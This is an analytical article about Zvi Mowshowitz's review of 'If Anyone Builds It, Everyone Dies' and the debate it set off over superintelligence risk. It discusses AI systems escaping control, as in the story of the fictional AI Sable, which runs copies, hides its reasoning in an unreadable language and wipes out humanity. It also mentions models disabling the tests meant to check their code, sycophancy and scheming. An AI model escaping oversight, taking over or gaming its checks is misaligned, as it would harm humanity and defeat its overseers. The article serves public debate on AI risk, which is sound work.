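# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

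## The book and Mowshowitz's verdict on it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a machine far more intelligent than people, everyone will die. The book came out on 16 September 2025. Nine days later, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, introduced it as a New York Times bestseller in a podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote one of the more detailed reviews. He accepted nearly all of the argument, added one word to its conclusion and declined to endorse the book's proposed remedy.

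Yudkowsky began his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental ability. Shakeel Hashim recounts in Transformer's *Book Review* that Yudkowsky soon came to believe such a machine would be hard to control and possibly deadly, and turned to safety research and warning others. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2022 he sounded close to despair. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post from 1 April that year, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

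Soares is MIRI's president. Two days after the book's release, he called for an international ban on research toward superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025). He was still making the case a year later on Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026). Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which follows AI in very long weekly issues. Nathan Labenz called it essential when he hosted Mowshowitz for a tenth time, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025).

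### What the book claims

The book defines superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. It divides mental work into predicting what will happen and steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. A driver predicts that the bridge will be jammed and steers by taking the tunnel. The definition excludes tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, at which no machine can beat a careful child. Yudkowsky and Soares did not think any AI met this definition when they wrote. The book is not about the harms of lesser systems, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, which Mowshowitz thinks people can probably muddle through.

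Current techniques are the methods used to build the large language models behind chatbots. Engineers start with billions of numbers set at random. They then use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust those numbers repeatedly so that the model's output scores better, first on a huge general body of data and then on a smaller, more specific one. Nobody picks the individual numbers or knows in any detail why the finished set produces the answers it does. Soares describes AIs as "grown not crafted". In the book, he and Yudkowsky compare the numbers to a person's DNA. A geneticist can tell from DNA that someone has blue eyes, and could in theory work out everything else, but no one knows enough to do that.

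Alignment is the task of getting an AI to want, and so to do, what its makers or humanity want. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Mowshowitz's review both use the word this way throughout, without implying anything about feelings.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, literally everyone on Earth will die. The title omits the qualifiers about techniques and understanding, which limit the claim to a particular way of building machines. The thesis would not cover a method whose results engineers could understand and check.

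Mowshowitz restates the claim in his review, titled *Book Review*, keeping the qualifier about techniques but changing "present understanding" to "present conditions". The new phrase is broader and could include the rivalry between companies and the lack of any treaty as well as the state of the science. He does not remark on the change, and it probably makes little difference to the argument, though it allows for more ways the world could improve before anyone builds superintelligence.

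The "if" is just as important. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when superintelligence will arrive. They argue that it is often easier to predict where a technology will end up than when or how it will get there, and they present their forecast as one of the easy ones. A reader can therefore accept their conditional claim while doubting that anyone will build superintelligence soon. The journalist Matthew Yglesias does so in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (the second "Anyone" is Mowshowitz's slip). Yglesias does not believe the companies that say they are a year or two from superintelligence, but he still thinks that releasing one at current levels of understanding would be profoundly dangerous.

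The book is 233 pages long, excluding references, and has three parts. The first explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous, because its makers could not choose its goals precisely and a powerful enough AI with other goals would have no use for people. The second describes one possible way events might go, through a story about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and takes over the world. The third proposes an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI and monitor advanced chips. Chapters open with parables, which reviewers later disagreed about.

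### The review

Mowshowitz accidentally posted his review and emailed it to subscribers on Friday 12 September, before the book's release. He explained the mistake in his first roundup of other people's reactions, which came out on Wednesday the 17th, the day after the release. That date is inferred from his weekly issue, *AI #134*, which places the roundup "yesterday" and the full review "tomorrow". The full review appeared on Friday the 19th, and a second roundup, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed around 23 September. His replies to critics are therefore mostly in the roundups, and the review itself engages with very few critics.

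Mowshowitz agrees with the book's thesis, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". He is meaningfully less confident than the authors, in large part because he hopes that a sufficiently well-made AI might end up aiming at what its makers should have asked for. This difference does not change his view of what AI labs should do next. He reasons that even without the authors' near-certainty, it is highly unwise to go ahead with a project that will probably kill everyone under anything like current conditions.

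Mowshowitz does not join the book's call for a ban, because he says he is not convinced that a ban is the only way to survive. He does want governments to start building the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty in case they need one. He also thinks that people who believe a ban is necessary should argue for it openly, and he praises the authors for doing so.

Mowshowitz calls the book the best explanation of the problem he has seen for non-experts, and he urges everyone to read it, ideally before his review. The arguments will be familiar to his regular readers, but he finds the clarity of their presentation new, along with the hopeful message that humanity can still choose otherwise. He admits that this judgement is partly a guess, since he is not the kind of reader the book is for.

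Clara Collier questions this combination of praise and dissent in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. She notes that Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander both recommend the book to general readers although they are much less certain of its main premise. She thinks people who worry about AI are tempted to welcome anything that draws attention to the risk, and she objects that details matter. This criticism is only half fair to Mowshowitz. He recommends the book chiefly because he thinks its central claim is probably true, which is a better reason than publicity. But the ban is more than a detail, since it takes up much of the last third of the book, and he recommends the whole book.

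Mowshowitz describes his review as a further condensation of the book, with the style somewhat changed and some of his own perspective added. He quotes the authors at length, but between quotations he often states their argument in his own voice, with his own jokes, and without saying where the paraphrase stops. He does flag some additions, noting that the authors never use the word "orthogonality", his heading for the idea that a mind's intelligence does not determine its aims. He also disputes that their picture of intelligence fits ordinary people. Drawing on an essay by Sarah Constantin, he argues that humans spend most of their time predicting and following habits, and only occasionally steer deliberately. His claims that monitoring the world's chips is technically feasible, and that it would restrict practical freedom less than Britain's Online Safety Act does, are his own opinions,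 not the book's. He gives little support for the comparison with Britain, and a commenter challenged him on it.

### MIRI and the companies it warned against

The two voices are easiest to tell apart in passages about MIRI's own past. The authors write that MIRI's work had some effects they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". At a conference MIRI organised, they introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded what became Google DeepMind, to their first major funder. They also report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Yudkowsky had got many people there interested in artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start the company.

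Mowshowitz writes more bluntly that the warnings "backfired spectacularly", and he borrows a joke from Benjamin Hoffman, who called the book *Torment Nexus II*. The Torment Nexus comes from a running internet joke in which a novelist invents a horrible device as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. In Mowshowitz's telling, MIRI's warnings advertised the technology to ambitious people, who reasoned that anything that could end the world must be important, and that it was better to build it first than to let somebody worse do so.

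Hashim tells much the same story but names more people. The funder was Peter Thiel, and Greg Brockman read Yudkowsky avidly before co-founding OpenAI. Hashim also quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

The people who made the introduction to Thiel admit it, and there is little reason to doubt them. Mowshowitz goes too far, though, in saying that the backfiring involved "funding DeepMind", since MIRI supplied the contact and Thiel supplied the money. Altman's remarks are weaker evidence because he holds a rival view of the technology, and Hashim hears him "twisting the knife". Neither piece of evidence rules out that the companies would have been founded anyway, with other backers and inspirations. The episode does support the more modest claim that the same warning can frighten some readers and draw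 others into the field, and the authors have seen both happen.

### The roundups and the quarrel over style

In the two roundups, Mowshowitz sorts other people's reactions by their attitude to the book. The first runs from the endorsements on the book's website through positive reviews and podcasts to "friendly skeptical" and "actively negative" reactions. In the second, he adds a "guarded positive" category, gives several critics who wrote at length their own headings, and includes people who were annoyed by the critics.

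Two headings in Mowshowitz's second roundup call critics' work disappointing, one for Collier's review and the other for a set of arguments by the philosopher Will MacAskill. *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, in Hashim's newsletter Transformer, lists Collier's review among the best critical ones the newsletter's writers had read. It also lists one by Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz counts among the positive reactions. Piper had written in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the only question worth asking about the book is whether its central claim is correct. Mowshowitz seems to judge everyone by that standard, which would explain why he thanks the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for a review that calls the book deeply flawed. Marcus concentrated on the danger, and Mowshowitz wanted more reviews like that.

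By the same standard, the long argument about the book's prose looks like a distraction, and Mowshowitz partly treats it as one. Hashim, who made the case against the writing, agrees with the book's message and admires some of its analogies, but he found the sentences tortuous, the tone smug and the parables needlessly self-referential, so that a short book felt interminable. He also faults its explanations. The book spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl but mentions chain-of-thought reasoning (the working that a model writes out before it answers) without properly saying what it is. He thinks this matters because people who propose such a drastic remedy need to project competence, and in his view the fantasy-novel flourishes do not.

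Mowshowitz liked the style, but granted that it is not for everyone. He argues that much of what looks like bad or obvious writing about AI is "necessary shadowboxing". Writers on the subject are misread so often, whether deliberately or through honest confusion, that they learn to address each misreading in advance, which seems laboured to readers who would never have misread them. This plausibly explains how Yudkowsky came to write as he does. It answers Hashim less well, because a newcomer who does not know about the misreadings still has to get through the sentences.

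Other readers disagreed about which parts were well written. Piper thought the first half was weak and the second stronger, whereas Timothy Lee, who doubts the book's central arguments, liked the first few chapters best. John Pressman objected to using parables at all, saying that a real and urgent threat does not begin with "Once Upon a Time". James Miller, an academic who has written a lot of journalism, replied in effect that such critics were not the book's intended audience, which was the general public.

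Miller is probably right about the audience, but his point also counts against the book's admirers, because nearly everyone in the quarrel, including Mowshowitz, already knew the arguments. Mowshowitz's evidence from outside that group is weak: eighth place on Apple's nonfiction chart, second in Britain, and average ratings of 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Those ratings came within days of publication, from people who had already wanted to read the book.

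## Mowshowitz's case that superintelligence would probably kill everyone

Mowshowitz gave his shortest version of the argument while correcting someone else's. Gary Marcus had boiled the book down to three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come and be smarter than people, any such AI will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and people can do nothing about it except not build it. In his second roundup, Mowshowitz replaced these with three of his own, which run roughly as follows:

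1. Superintelligence is a real possibility and could arrive soon.
2. If people build it with anything like current techniques, it will in effect maximise some goal and try to rearrange atoms to suit that goal, in ways that humans are unlikely to survive.
3. Once it exists, if its makers got it wrong, it will be too late to stop it. So for now people have to not build it.

Mowshowitz drops the word "inevitably", and his AI does not set out to kill anyone, so his premises are easier to defend than the ones Marcus attacked. His argument depends most on the second premise, and he spends much of the review defending it.

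### Intelligence and aims

Mowshowitz accepts the book's account of intelligence as prediction and steering, though he thinks people mostly act out of habit. He considers habit the correct solution for a mind with as little computing power and data as a human has. In his view, people get better at something largely by improving their habits, which they occasionally change when they want a different result. He writes that a sufficiently advanced mind without those limits would always predict and then steer. He doesn't argue for this, and "always" is too strong, since any physical machine has some limits. But his argument requires only that an AI steer deliberately when the stakes are high, and that the people it is up against often don't.

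Mowshowitz uses the term orthogonality for the point that the ability to steer does not determine the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a driver who ends up at the supermarket. She has succeeded if she wanted groceries but failed if she was trying to reach an emergency room, so nobody can tell how well she steered without knowing where she meant to go. The example makes it plausible that a very intelligent mind could aim at almost anything, but later steps in the argument have to show that it would aim at something bad.

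According to the book, the remaining human advantage over AI is generality, the ability to predict and steer across many kinds of problem. An octopus may be better at controlling eight arms, but people do well at far more things. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, knew more than any single person yet seemed "shallow" beside a twelve-year-old, and that AIs would not always seem so. Mowshowitz calls this a major crux, because many people assume that AIs will never have whatever the twelve-year-old has. He is confident that they will, but offers little argument beyond the book's point that physics permits machines to outdo brains.

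Later evidence has favoured him. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception.

AIs may also help to build their successors. In an intelligence explosion, an AI makes a smarter AI, which makes a smarter one still, until the process runs into physical limits. The book points out that a supernova has limits too, and still gets hot enough to vaporise nearby planets. Mowshowitz suggests calling this the second intelligence explosion, the first being humanity's rise through farming, writing and science, which met many bottlenecks and was still extremely fast compared with everything before it. Nobody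 knows how capable an AI must be to start the loop, and the book allows that many AIs less intelligent than a person might manage it if they ran for long enough. This affects how soon superintelligence might arrive, but the rest of the case would stand even if people built it directly.

### How training produces wants

The book describes today's AIs, which are grown rather than crafted, as in some sense "truly alien minds". Mowshowitz adds a reason to believe this. If you are very similar to a person, you can predict what they will say by noticing what you would say. A system very unlike that person will usually do best with a quite different method, so a model can write like a human without thinking like one. This is a good reason to expect AI minds to be somewhat alien, though it doesn't show how alien. Mowshowitz also complains that people exaggerate how well they understand these systems,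 and that some have falsely told Congress that researchers have solved the problem of AIs being black boxes.

The book then argues that training a mind to succeed can make it want things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who caught prey and found shelter, regardless of whether they wanted to. Preferences evolved as a side effect, because wanting is an effective way of getting things done. The book says tenacity is best understood as "a property of moves that win" rather than a property of minds.

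Mowshowitz argues that a skill is no use to a mind with no inclination to use it, so training that instils the skill must also instil the inclination. He adds that because "everything trains everything", a model that learns to want success at one type of task will come to want success more generally.

Mowshowitz's example is o1's behaviour in a security exercise, where the aim was to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target machine had failed to start, and o1 found a way to start it that also made it output the text directly. This is good evidence of persistence, since o1 worked around the fault instead of stopping. It is weaker evidence for the kind of wanting that the rest of the case requires, because o1 was still doing the task that people had given it. Mowshowitz argues that acquiring a skill brings an inclination to use it, but he comes closer to asserting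 that the inclination then spreads well beyond the trained tasks.

### From Y to X to A, B, C, D and E

Mowshowitz explains how training could give an AI goals its developers did not intend. Developers want some outcome, Y, but cannot specify it exactly, so they train the model on an approximation, X. The trained model has a bundle of drives, A, B, C, D and E, which together produce X under the conditions of training. If conditions change so that A no longer leads to X, the model still pursues A.

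Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give true answers (Y) and trains it on answers that human raters approve of (X). The chatbot might acquire drives to state facts, to sound sure of itself, and to agree with whoever is asking. This mixture scores well while the raters are checking. With users who never check, the chatbot keeps sounding sure and agreeing with them but stops telling the truth. This invented example shows that training can go wrong in two places, because X may be a poor stand-in for Y, and the drives may be a poor stand-in for X.

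Mowshowitz, like the book, takes his evidence from evolution. Here X is passing on one's genes. Ancestors who liked rich food and sex tended to leave more descendants, so people inherited those likings. Then people invented ice cream and birth control, which let them satisfy those likings without helping to pass on their genes. Few people try to maximise their genetic fitness, even when they understand what natural selection favoured.

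The analogy illustrates only the gap between X and the drives, because natural selection has no intentions and therefore no Y. For the gap between Y and X, Mowshowitz relies on a general claim that efficiently maximising a specified X will almost always end badly if the system is capable enough, even without complications. He does not defend this claim at length.

The book's chapter on this is called "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website). Mowshowitz's heading is "You Don't Only Get What You Train For". The extra word may be stylistic, but it fits his milder position. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it is trained. Mowshowitz quotes this without objecting, but then says only that nobody knows how to hit X or Y more reliably using gradient descent or other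 known techniques. In his first roundup, he also denies that the book claims you can learn nothing from training about what a mind will want. So the scheme gives a fairly strong reason to expect some mismatch, but whether a modest mismatch is fatal depends on what a very powerful mind would do with it.

### Why it would not keep people

Mowshowitz answers this by going through the roles that people might hope to fill. A superintelligence would not find people useful or need them, because it could find better substitutes and build machines to replace them. Trade would not save them either, since it could make better use of their atoms itself. They would not make the best pets, because it could design something else that satisfied the same desire. It would not leave them alone if it could gain more by interfering. People would also cause it problems. They might set off nuclear weapons or build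 a rival superintelligence, and to keep them alive it would have to limit how much energy it generated so that the Earth did not overheat.

Mowshowitz applies the same argument five times. Whatever the AI wants, people may be a way of getting it, but they are almost certainly not the best way. When Clara Collier complained that the book treats this as obvious, Mowshowitz replied that it is obvious and that he would "die on this hill". His general reason is that, for any given target, a powerful enough search for the best solution is very unlikely to settle on one that involves humans. Past AIs did not have this problem because they were too weak to find or carry out solutions that leave humans out.

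The reasoning works for a mind that pursues its goal to the limit and doesn't value people for their own sake. If it cared about them even slightly, it might keep them around even if they weren't the best use of the space. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize this. Their two central points in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. Mowshowitz's list argues for the first point and largely assumes the second.

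Mowshowitz expects human deaths to be a side effect of what an AI does, not the result of malice, and he warns against dwelling on whether it would "try" to kill anyone. People likewise destroy many things they don't care about, and some they like, because those things are in the way. So he takes little comfort from the good manners of existing AIs. He grants that the machines replacing humanity might have some value of their own, but agrees with the authors that this too would take careful work and probably won't happen by default.

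Mowshowitz spends less effort on whether a superintelligence could win, which he considers very obvious. He argues that you can know a much better chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will make. He also says an AI could pay people to act for it and could make the money in many ways. He cites Truth Terminal, an AI with 250,000 Twitter followers and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. He recalls that many people thought it crazy when Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out what shape a protein takes. DeepMind then solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence. These examples are reasons to distrust claims about what an AI could never do, but they fall well short of showing that one could take over, which Mowshowitz supports mainly with the chess comparison.

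### Sable

The second part of the book puts these steps into a story. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a fictional company called Galvanic develops an AI, Sable, that kills off humanity with a laboratory-engineered cancer. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, and reasons in a synthetic language that people can't read. Its copies escape and gather resources, and the disease gives people a reason to let AI take over. The intelligence explosion happens only after people have lost control, and what is left of the Earth soon goes dark.

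Mowshowitz names three "hard steps" where a reader could reasonably object. He thinks the most important is that Sable's many copies work together, gathering resources to pursue some further goal. He does not defend this step separately, but rests it on the earlier claim that training gives AIs wants and on an assumption that the copies would want the same things.

Another hard step in the story is Sable gaining a large lead over other AIs by working out how to act as a unit. Mowshowitz concedes that the story would look different if Sable faced equally capable rivals, but he doesn't think it would end better, because competition between superintelligences would increase the pressures on people.

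The remaining step is that nobody discovers the escaped AI in a way that leads to a coordinated response. Mowshowitz presumes that plenty of people would suspect something was going horribly wrong, but that this would change very little. The book's precedent is leaded petrol, which people kept using for a long time, with great harm, because they had clear warning signs but no definitive proof. The book also cites Chernobyl and the Titanic, where people refused to believe that a disaster could have happened. These cases make this the best supported of the three steps. Still, people did eventually take the lead out of petrol, so the strength of the precedent depends on the claim that superintelligence would leave no time to correct the mistake.

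Mowshowitz thinks the best objection to the story is that superintelligence might not arise at all. He thinks the details matter much less, because Sable tries many tactics at once and needs only one to work. Marcus read the story as a long chain of improbabilities, and Mowshowitz replied that it describes forking paths. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, a plan that needs all five of its steps to succeed, each with a 30% chance, works about once in 400 attempts. An AI with five independent ways of reaching the same end, each with a 30% chance, gets there 83% of the time.

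This answer works well for the tactics but not for the hard steps, because the story needs all three. For those, Mowshowitz has to appeal to other stories with the same ending. He thinks people will probably put AIs in charge of everything without any struggle, and mentions that Albania has already appointed an AI minister. On his reading, the authors make things difficult for Sable on purpose, so that nobody can say people would never be stupid enough to hand over control.

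Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same on the book's website. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and they sketch other ways it could begin. AI progress might stall for a decade before someone finds a better algorithm. Or AIs might spread slowly through the economy without any breakthrough, while people fix each fault, until on an ordinary day the AIs are able to cut humanity out if they try. They add that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story. That is a fair defence, but it means the story of Sable gives the case no independent support, so it should not persuade anyone who rejects the claims about wanting and alignment.

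Scott Alexander worried that the scenario sounds like dramatic science fiction and relies too heavily on parallel scaling, the technique that makes Sable better as it runs on more machines. Mowshowitz replied that there is room for both approaches and that Yudkowsky and Soares try hard to show that most of the details could change. He also noted that Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which appeared after they wrote the story, uses something like parallel scaling. This makes the technique less fanciful, though it does not show that it would produce a leap like Sable's.

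Mowshowitz does allow that one detail, Sable's unreadable reasoning, might be essential. When he wrote, AI models still reasoned in human language, which people can inspect, and researchers from several labs and other organisations had called for keeping it that way. He doubts that human language will remain the most efficient medium for reasoning forever, or that the world is ready to coordinate on keeping it.

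### One try

Mowshowitz says he is mostly relaxed about problems that people can fix afterwards, but he thinks nobody could correct a failed superintelligence. Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but he does not think those experiments are a good guide to whether a solution will work on a superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* anticipates the objection that a clever scheme could allow a second try, and answers that people would get only one try at making that scheme work.

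The book supports this with three comparisons. A space probe works or fails after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it. Chernobyl had fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications, each of which makes failure more likely. In computer security, an attacker with enough time and resources will find the one situation in billions where a defence breaks, so the defence has to hold even in situations its designers would never normally meet.

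Only the space probe example involves having a single try, and a probe does not resist repair. The claim that a superintelligence would resist comes from the earlier steps of the argument, because a mind with the wrong aims and enough power would have good reason to stop people from changing it. If those steps are right, the one-try problem more or less follows for any AI strong enough to win against humans. Several critics dispute Mowshowitz's answer to the separate question of whether weaker AIs would first give people real practice.

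Mowshowitz adds that nobody knows when people will rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer turn back. This could happen without superintelligence, and while AI is still doing what people ask.

Mowshowitz says the existing plans for alignment range from "absurd and nonsensical" to "extremely terrible". He puts Elon Musk's idea of an AI that seeks truth at the absurd end, saying that nobody knows how to build one and that it would kill everyone anyway. OpenAI's "superalignment" plan was to have AIs help solve the alignment problem. Mowshowitz objects that an AI good enough to solve the hard parts would already be dangerous. He thinks having AIs work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is helpful but isn't a strategy. The book compares people with such plans to alchemists hoping to turn lead into gold, and he finds the comparison roughly fair.

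These judgements are brief, and Mowshowitz admits that he is repeating himself because he had seen no new proposals to criticise. Only his objection to superalignment offers much of an argument, and even that assumes that no AI could be both clever enough to do the crucial research and weak enough to be safe.

In the first roundup, Mowshowitz discusses a proposal from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI who thinks recent evidence should make people more hopeful. As Mowshowitz understands it, developers would improve on whatever Anthropic did with its model Claude Opus 3 and apply it to a more capable system. If they did this well enough, the AI would aim at what its makers should have meant, even where they failed to specify it. Mowshowitz stresses that this would not happen by default, and he is not optimistic that anyone could make it work, or that anything like current techniques would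 be enough. But he prefers it to every other technical plan he has seen, and he can imagine worlds in which it succeeds, which is why he says only that superintelligence would "probably" kill everyone.

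## Critics who doubt the prediction, and his replies

Kraus, in Lawfare, judged the book's thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Other critics had raised all three within days of the book's publication, and Mowshowitz answered them in his roundups. His answers vary considerably in quality, and in some he says only that someone has already dealt with the point.

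### Does gradual progress give more than one try?

Collier's main objection in her Asterisk review is that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp rise in AI ability from below human level to above it on most intellectual tasks, and that the book barely argues for one. The book says people get one shot at aligning a superintelligence. She thinks this makes sense only if existing AIs are so unlike the eventual superintelligence that people can learn nothing about it by studying them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one shot. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that they have spent plenty of time there.

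MacAskill made a related point in a short review on X. He thinks the book skips the crucial period, when AIs go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. During that period people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next models, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. So he would ask whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below general human ability, then whether humans and that AI together can align the next one up, and so on, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence.

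The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris liked most of the book but thought it switched between stating its thesis with qualifiers and without them. Even if a superintelligence built in today's world would kill everyone, the real one might arrive decades from now, after people have lived with quite powerful AIs for some time and researchers have become far more used to AIs doing harmful things that nobody intended. The argument works only if these differences don't matter, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book to show that they don't.

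Mowshowitz replies in his second roundup that the book does not depend on an intelligence explosion or on there being only one AI. He says that reading Collier felt like arguing with a phantom. He also argues that continuous progress does not rule out a later explosion, and tells her to extend the curves. He thinks that what people now call slow progress is still so fast that they effectively get one shot, after a great many clear warnings that they are ignoring. He gives MacAskill a similar answer, adding that some jumps in ability seem unavoidable and that AI has already made some.

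Mowshowitz's reply to Shlegeris is weaker. He complains that Shlegeris never says how the two worlds would differ, but Shlegeris names several differences, including more experienced researchers and powerful earlier AIs. Mowshowitz also makes a mistake when he says the book does not defend the idea of an intelligence explosion because it argues only about what happens if one occurs. The book argues about what happens if anyone builds superintelligence, by whatever route. A reader who took his version literally could dismiss the argument by saying that an explosion is unlikely.

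Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, gives a fuller defence in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. People have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but they get only one real attempt to deflect it, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. He agrees that a long period with weaker AIs would teach people useful things, much as a video game player practises on easy enemies before meeting the boss. But he counts this as learning from failures on easier problems, not as a second attempt at the hard one. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks current alignment work is insufficient rather than irrelevant.

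Collier replied in the comments, agreeing that her wording had been inaccurate. She had drafted finer distinctions between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and other kinds of jump, but then used the most extreme wording. She stood by her claim that the story needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In the story, Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and can then plan its escape. She asked why lessons from existing models would not help contain Sable if its new abilities were only a stronger version of what those models do. Another commenter objected that the story relies on three technical advances no stranger than those between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same thoughts but couldn't act on them.

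Harms is right about the word "try", given how he defines it, but the definition doesn't settle as much as he needs it to. Everyone in this exchange agrees that people will learn something from weaker AIs, but they disagree about how much of it will apply to stronger ones. Harms gives one good reason to expect stronger AIs to behave differently. An AI that cannot take over the world has no use for thinking about doing so, so the first one that can might also be the first to scheme in earnest. He admits that it might not be. His argument therefore doesn't refute Collier's case against certainty, and she says she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of death. Mowshowitz had already given up certainty, so her best argument weakens the book's position more than his.

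She also doubted that intelligence alone is enough. Taking over the world requires solving many practical problems, and the biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that anyone could engineer the necessary organisms without long rounds of laboratory experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outdo human experts but still cannot overthrow humanity, and the result would depend on how people respond. Mowshowitz's comparison with a stronger chess player does not answer this objection, because winning at chess does not require slow physical experiments.

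Mowshowitz conceded more to Jeffrey Ladish, who defended the book against Collier but thought she had come close to a better criticism. Ladish said Yudkowsky had turned out to be quite wrong that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny, so people might be able to use AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman to help with alignment research. Mowshowitz agreed that the period when such AIs are available is "a major source of hope". He still called Yudkowsky's argument more right than wrong, because he expects the period to last years, not decades, but he wrote that people can do a lot even in months if they use them well. This fits poorly with his reason for dismissing OpenAI's superalignment plan, which was that any AI able to solve the hard parts would already be dangerous.

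### Can training instil good enough values?

Marcus took comfort that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that the book predicts indifference, not malice. This answers Marcus, because present behaviour is reassuring only if it shows that AIs care about people, and a lack of hostility doesn't show that. Marcus also wished the book had explored other ways of building AI, including rules such as "avoid causing harm to humans". Mowshowitz replied that such rules are known not to work, and that this was the whole point of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Those stories illustrate how a simple rule can go wrong, but as fiction they don't prove that such rules fail.

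In the first roundup, Mowshowitz picks out three doubts from the economist Robin Hanson's response to the book. Hanson thinks happy minds are probably common, so a future full of AIs need not be worthless. He doubts that a mind's training gives no clue to what it will want later. He also doubts that people can influence AIs only at the start, since there might be a long period in which people react to the AIs' varied behaviour and reward what they like.

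Mowshowitz grants that one can doubt whether happiness is rare, but says he can imagine worlds full of happy minds to which he would assign no value. That is a disagreement about what is good, and it doesn't affect the prediction, since everyone could be dead in either case. On the second doubt, he is right that the book never made so strong a claim. Even the summary of the argument that Hanson starts from says only that training "tells you little". Mowshowitz's reply to the third doubt is mostly assertion. He says that once AI is sufficiently superhuman, human influence declines quickly, and there is no reason to think people's rewards would matter much. Hanson was asking about the period before that, which Collier and MacAskill also wanted the book to discuss.

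MacAskill accepted the comparison between training and evolution as a way to show beginners that a trained mind may want unexpected things in new circumstances, but he rejected it as a guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that developers will be trying to make AIs that keep their intended goals in new circumstances, while evolution did not select for creatures that would still maximise their genetic fitness in a modern city. Developers can also, he said, observe an AI in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, shape it in much finer detail than evolution could, look inside it to some extent, and train away any general desire for power.

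Mowshowitz says that the book and many people elsewhere have robustly answered this objection, but he doesn't repeat the answer. The book grants that if every complication showed up early and had an easy fix, only a foolish developer's AI would kill everyone. But it argues that some complications will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own aims or built further AIs, when it is too late to test for them. This is a real reply to MacAskill's point about watching the AI in many situations, because nobody can stage a convincing test of what an AI would do if it had the world in its power. The argument shows that the tools MacAskill lists may miss something, but not that they are useless.

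Collier argued that the most capable AIs learn from human writing, and that when they have misbehaved, their motives have not looked especially alien to her. Sycophantic chatbots, for example, flatter people because it keeps them using the product. The book's example of strange AI behavior is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which raged at the journalist Kevin Roose after failing to break up his marriage. Collier replied that jealousy is a familiar human motive, and that such open hostility is now vanishingly rare among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Harms doubted that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any. He also pointed to failures that are not hostile, such as models that quietly disable the tests meant to check their code. Collier herself did not expect the fixes for a small 2023 chatbot to hold for much more capable systems, so she and Harms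 disagreed less than it may seem.

John Pressman went further and claimed that researchers have solved the problem of loading human values into a machine. He distinguished this from solving alignment, which he thinks the world is still on course to fail at badly. Mowshowitz replied, without giving an argument, that Pressman greatly overstates his case and presents it in a hostile and esoteric way. He also said that there was something important in it, and that he thinks alignment is somewhat easier than the book suggests, largely for related reasons.

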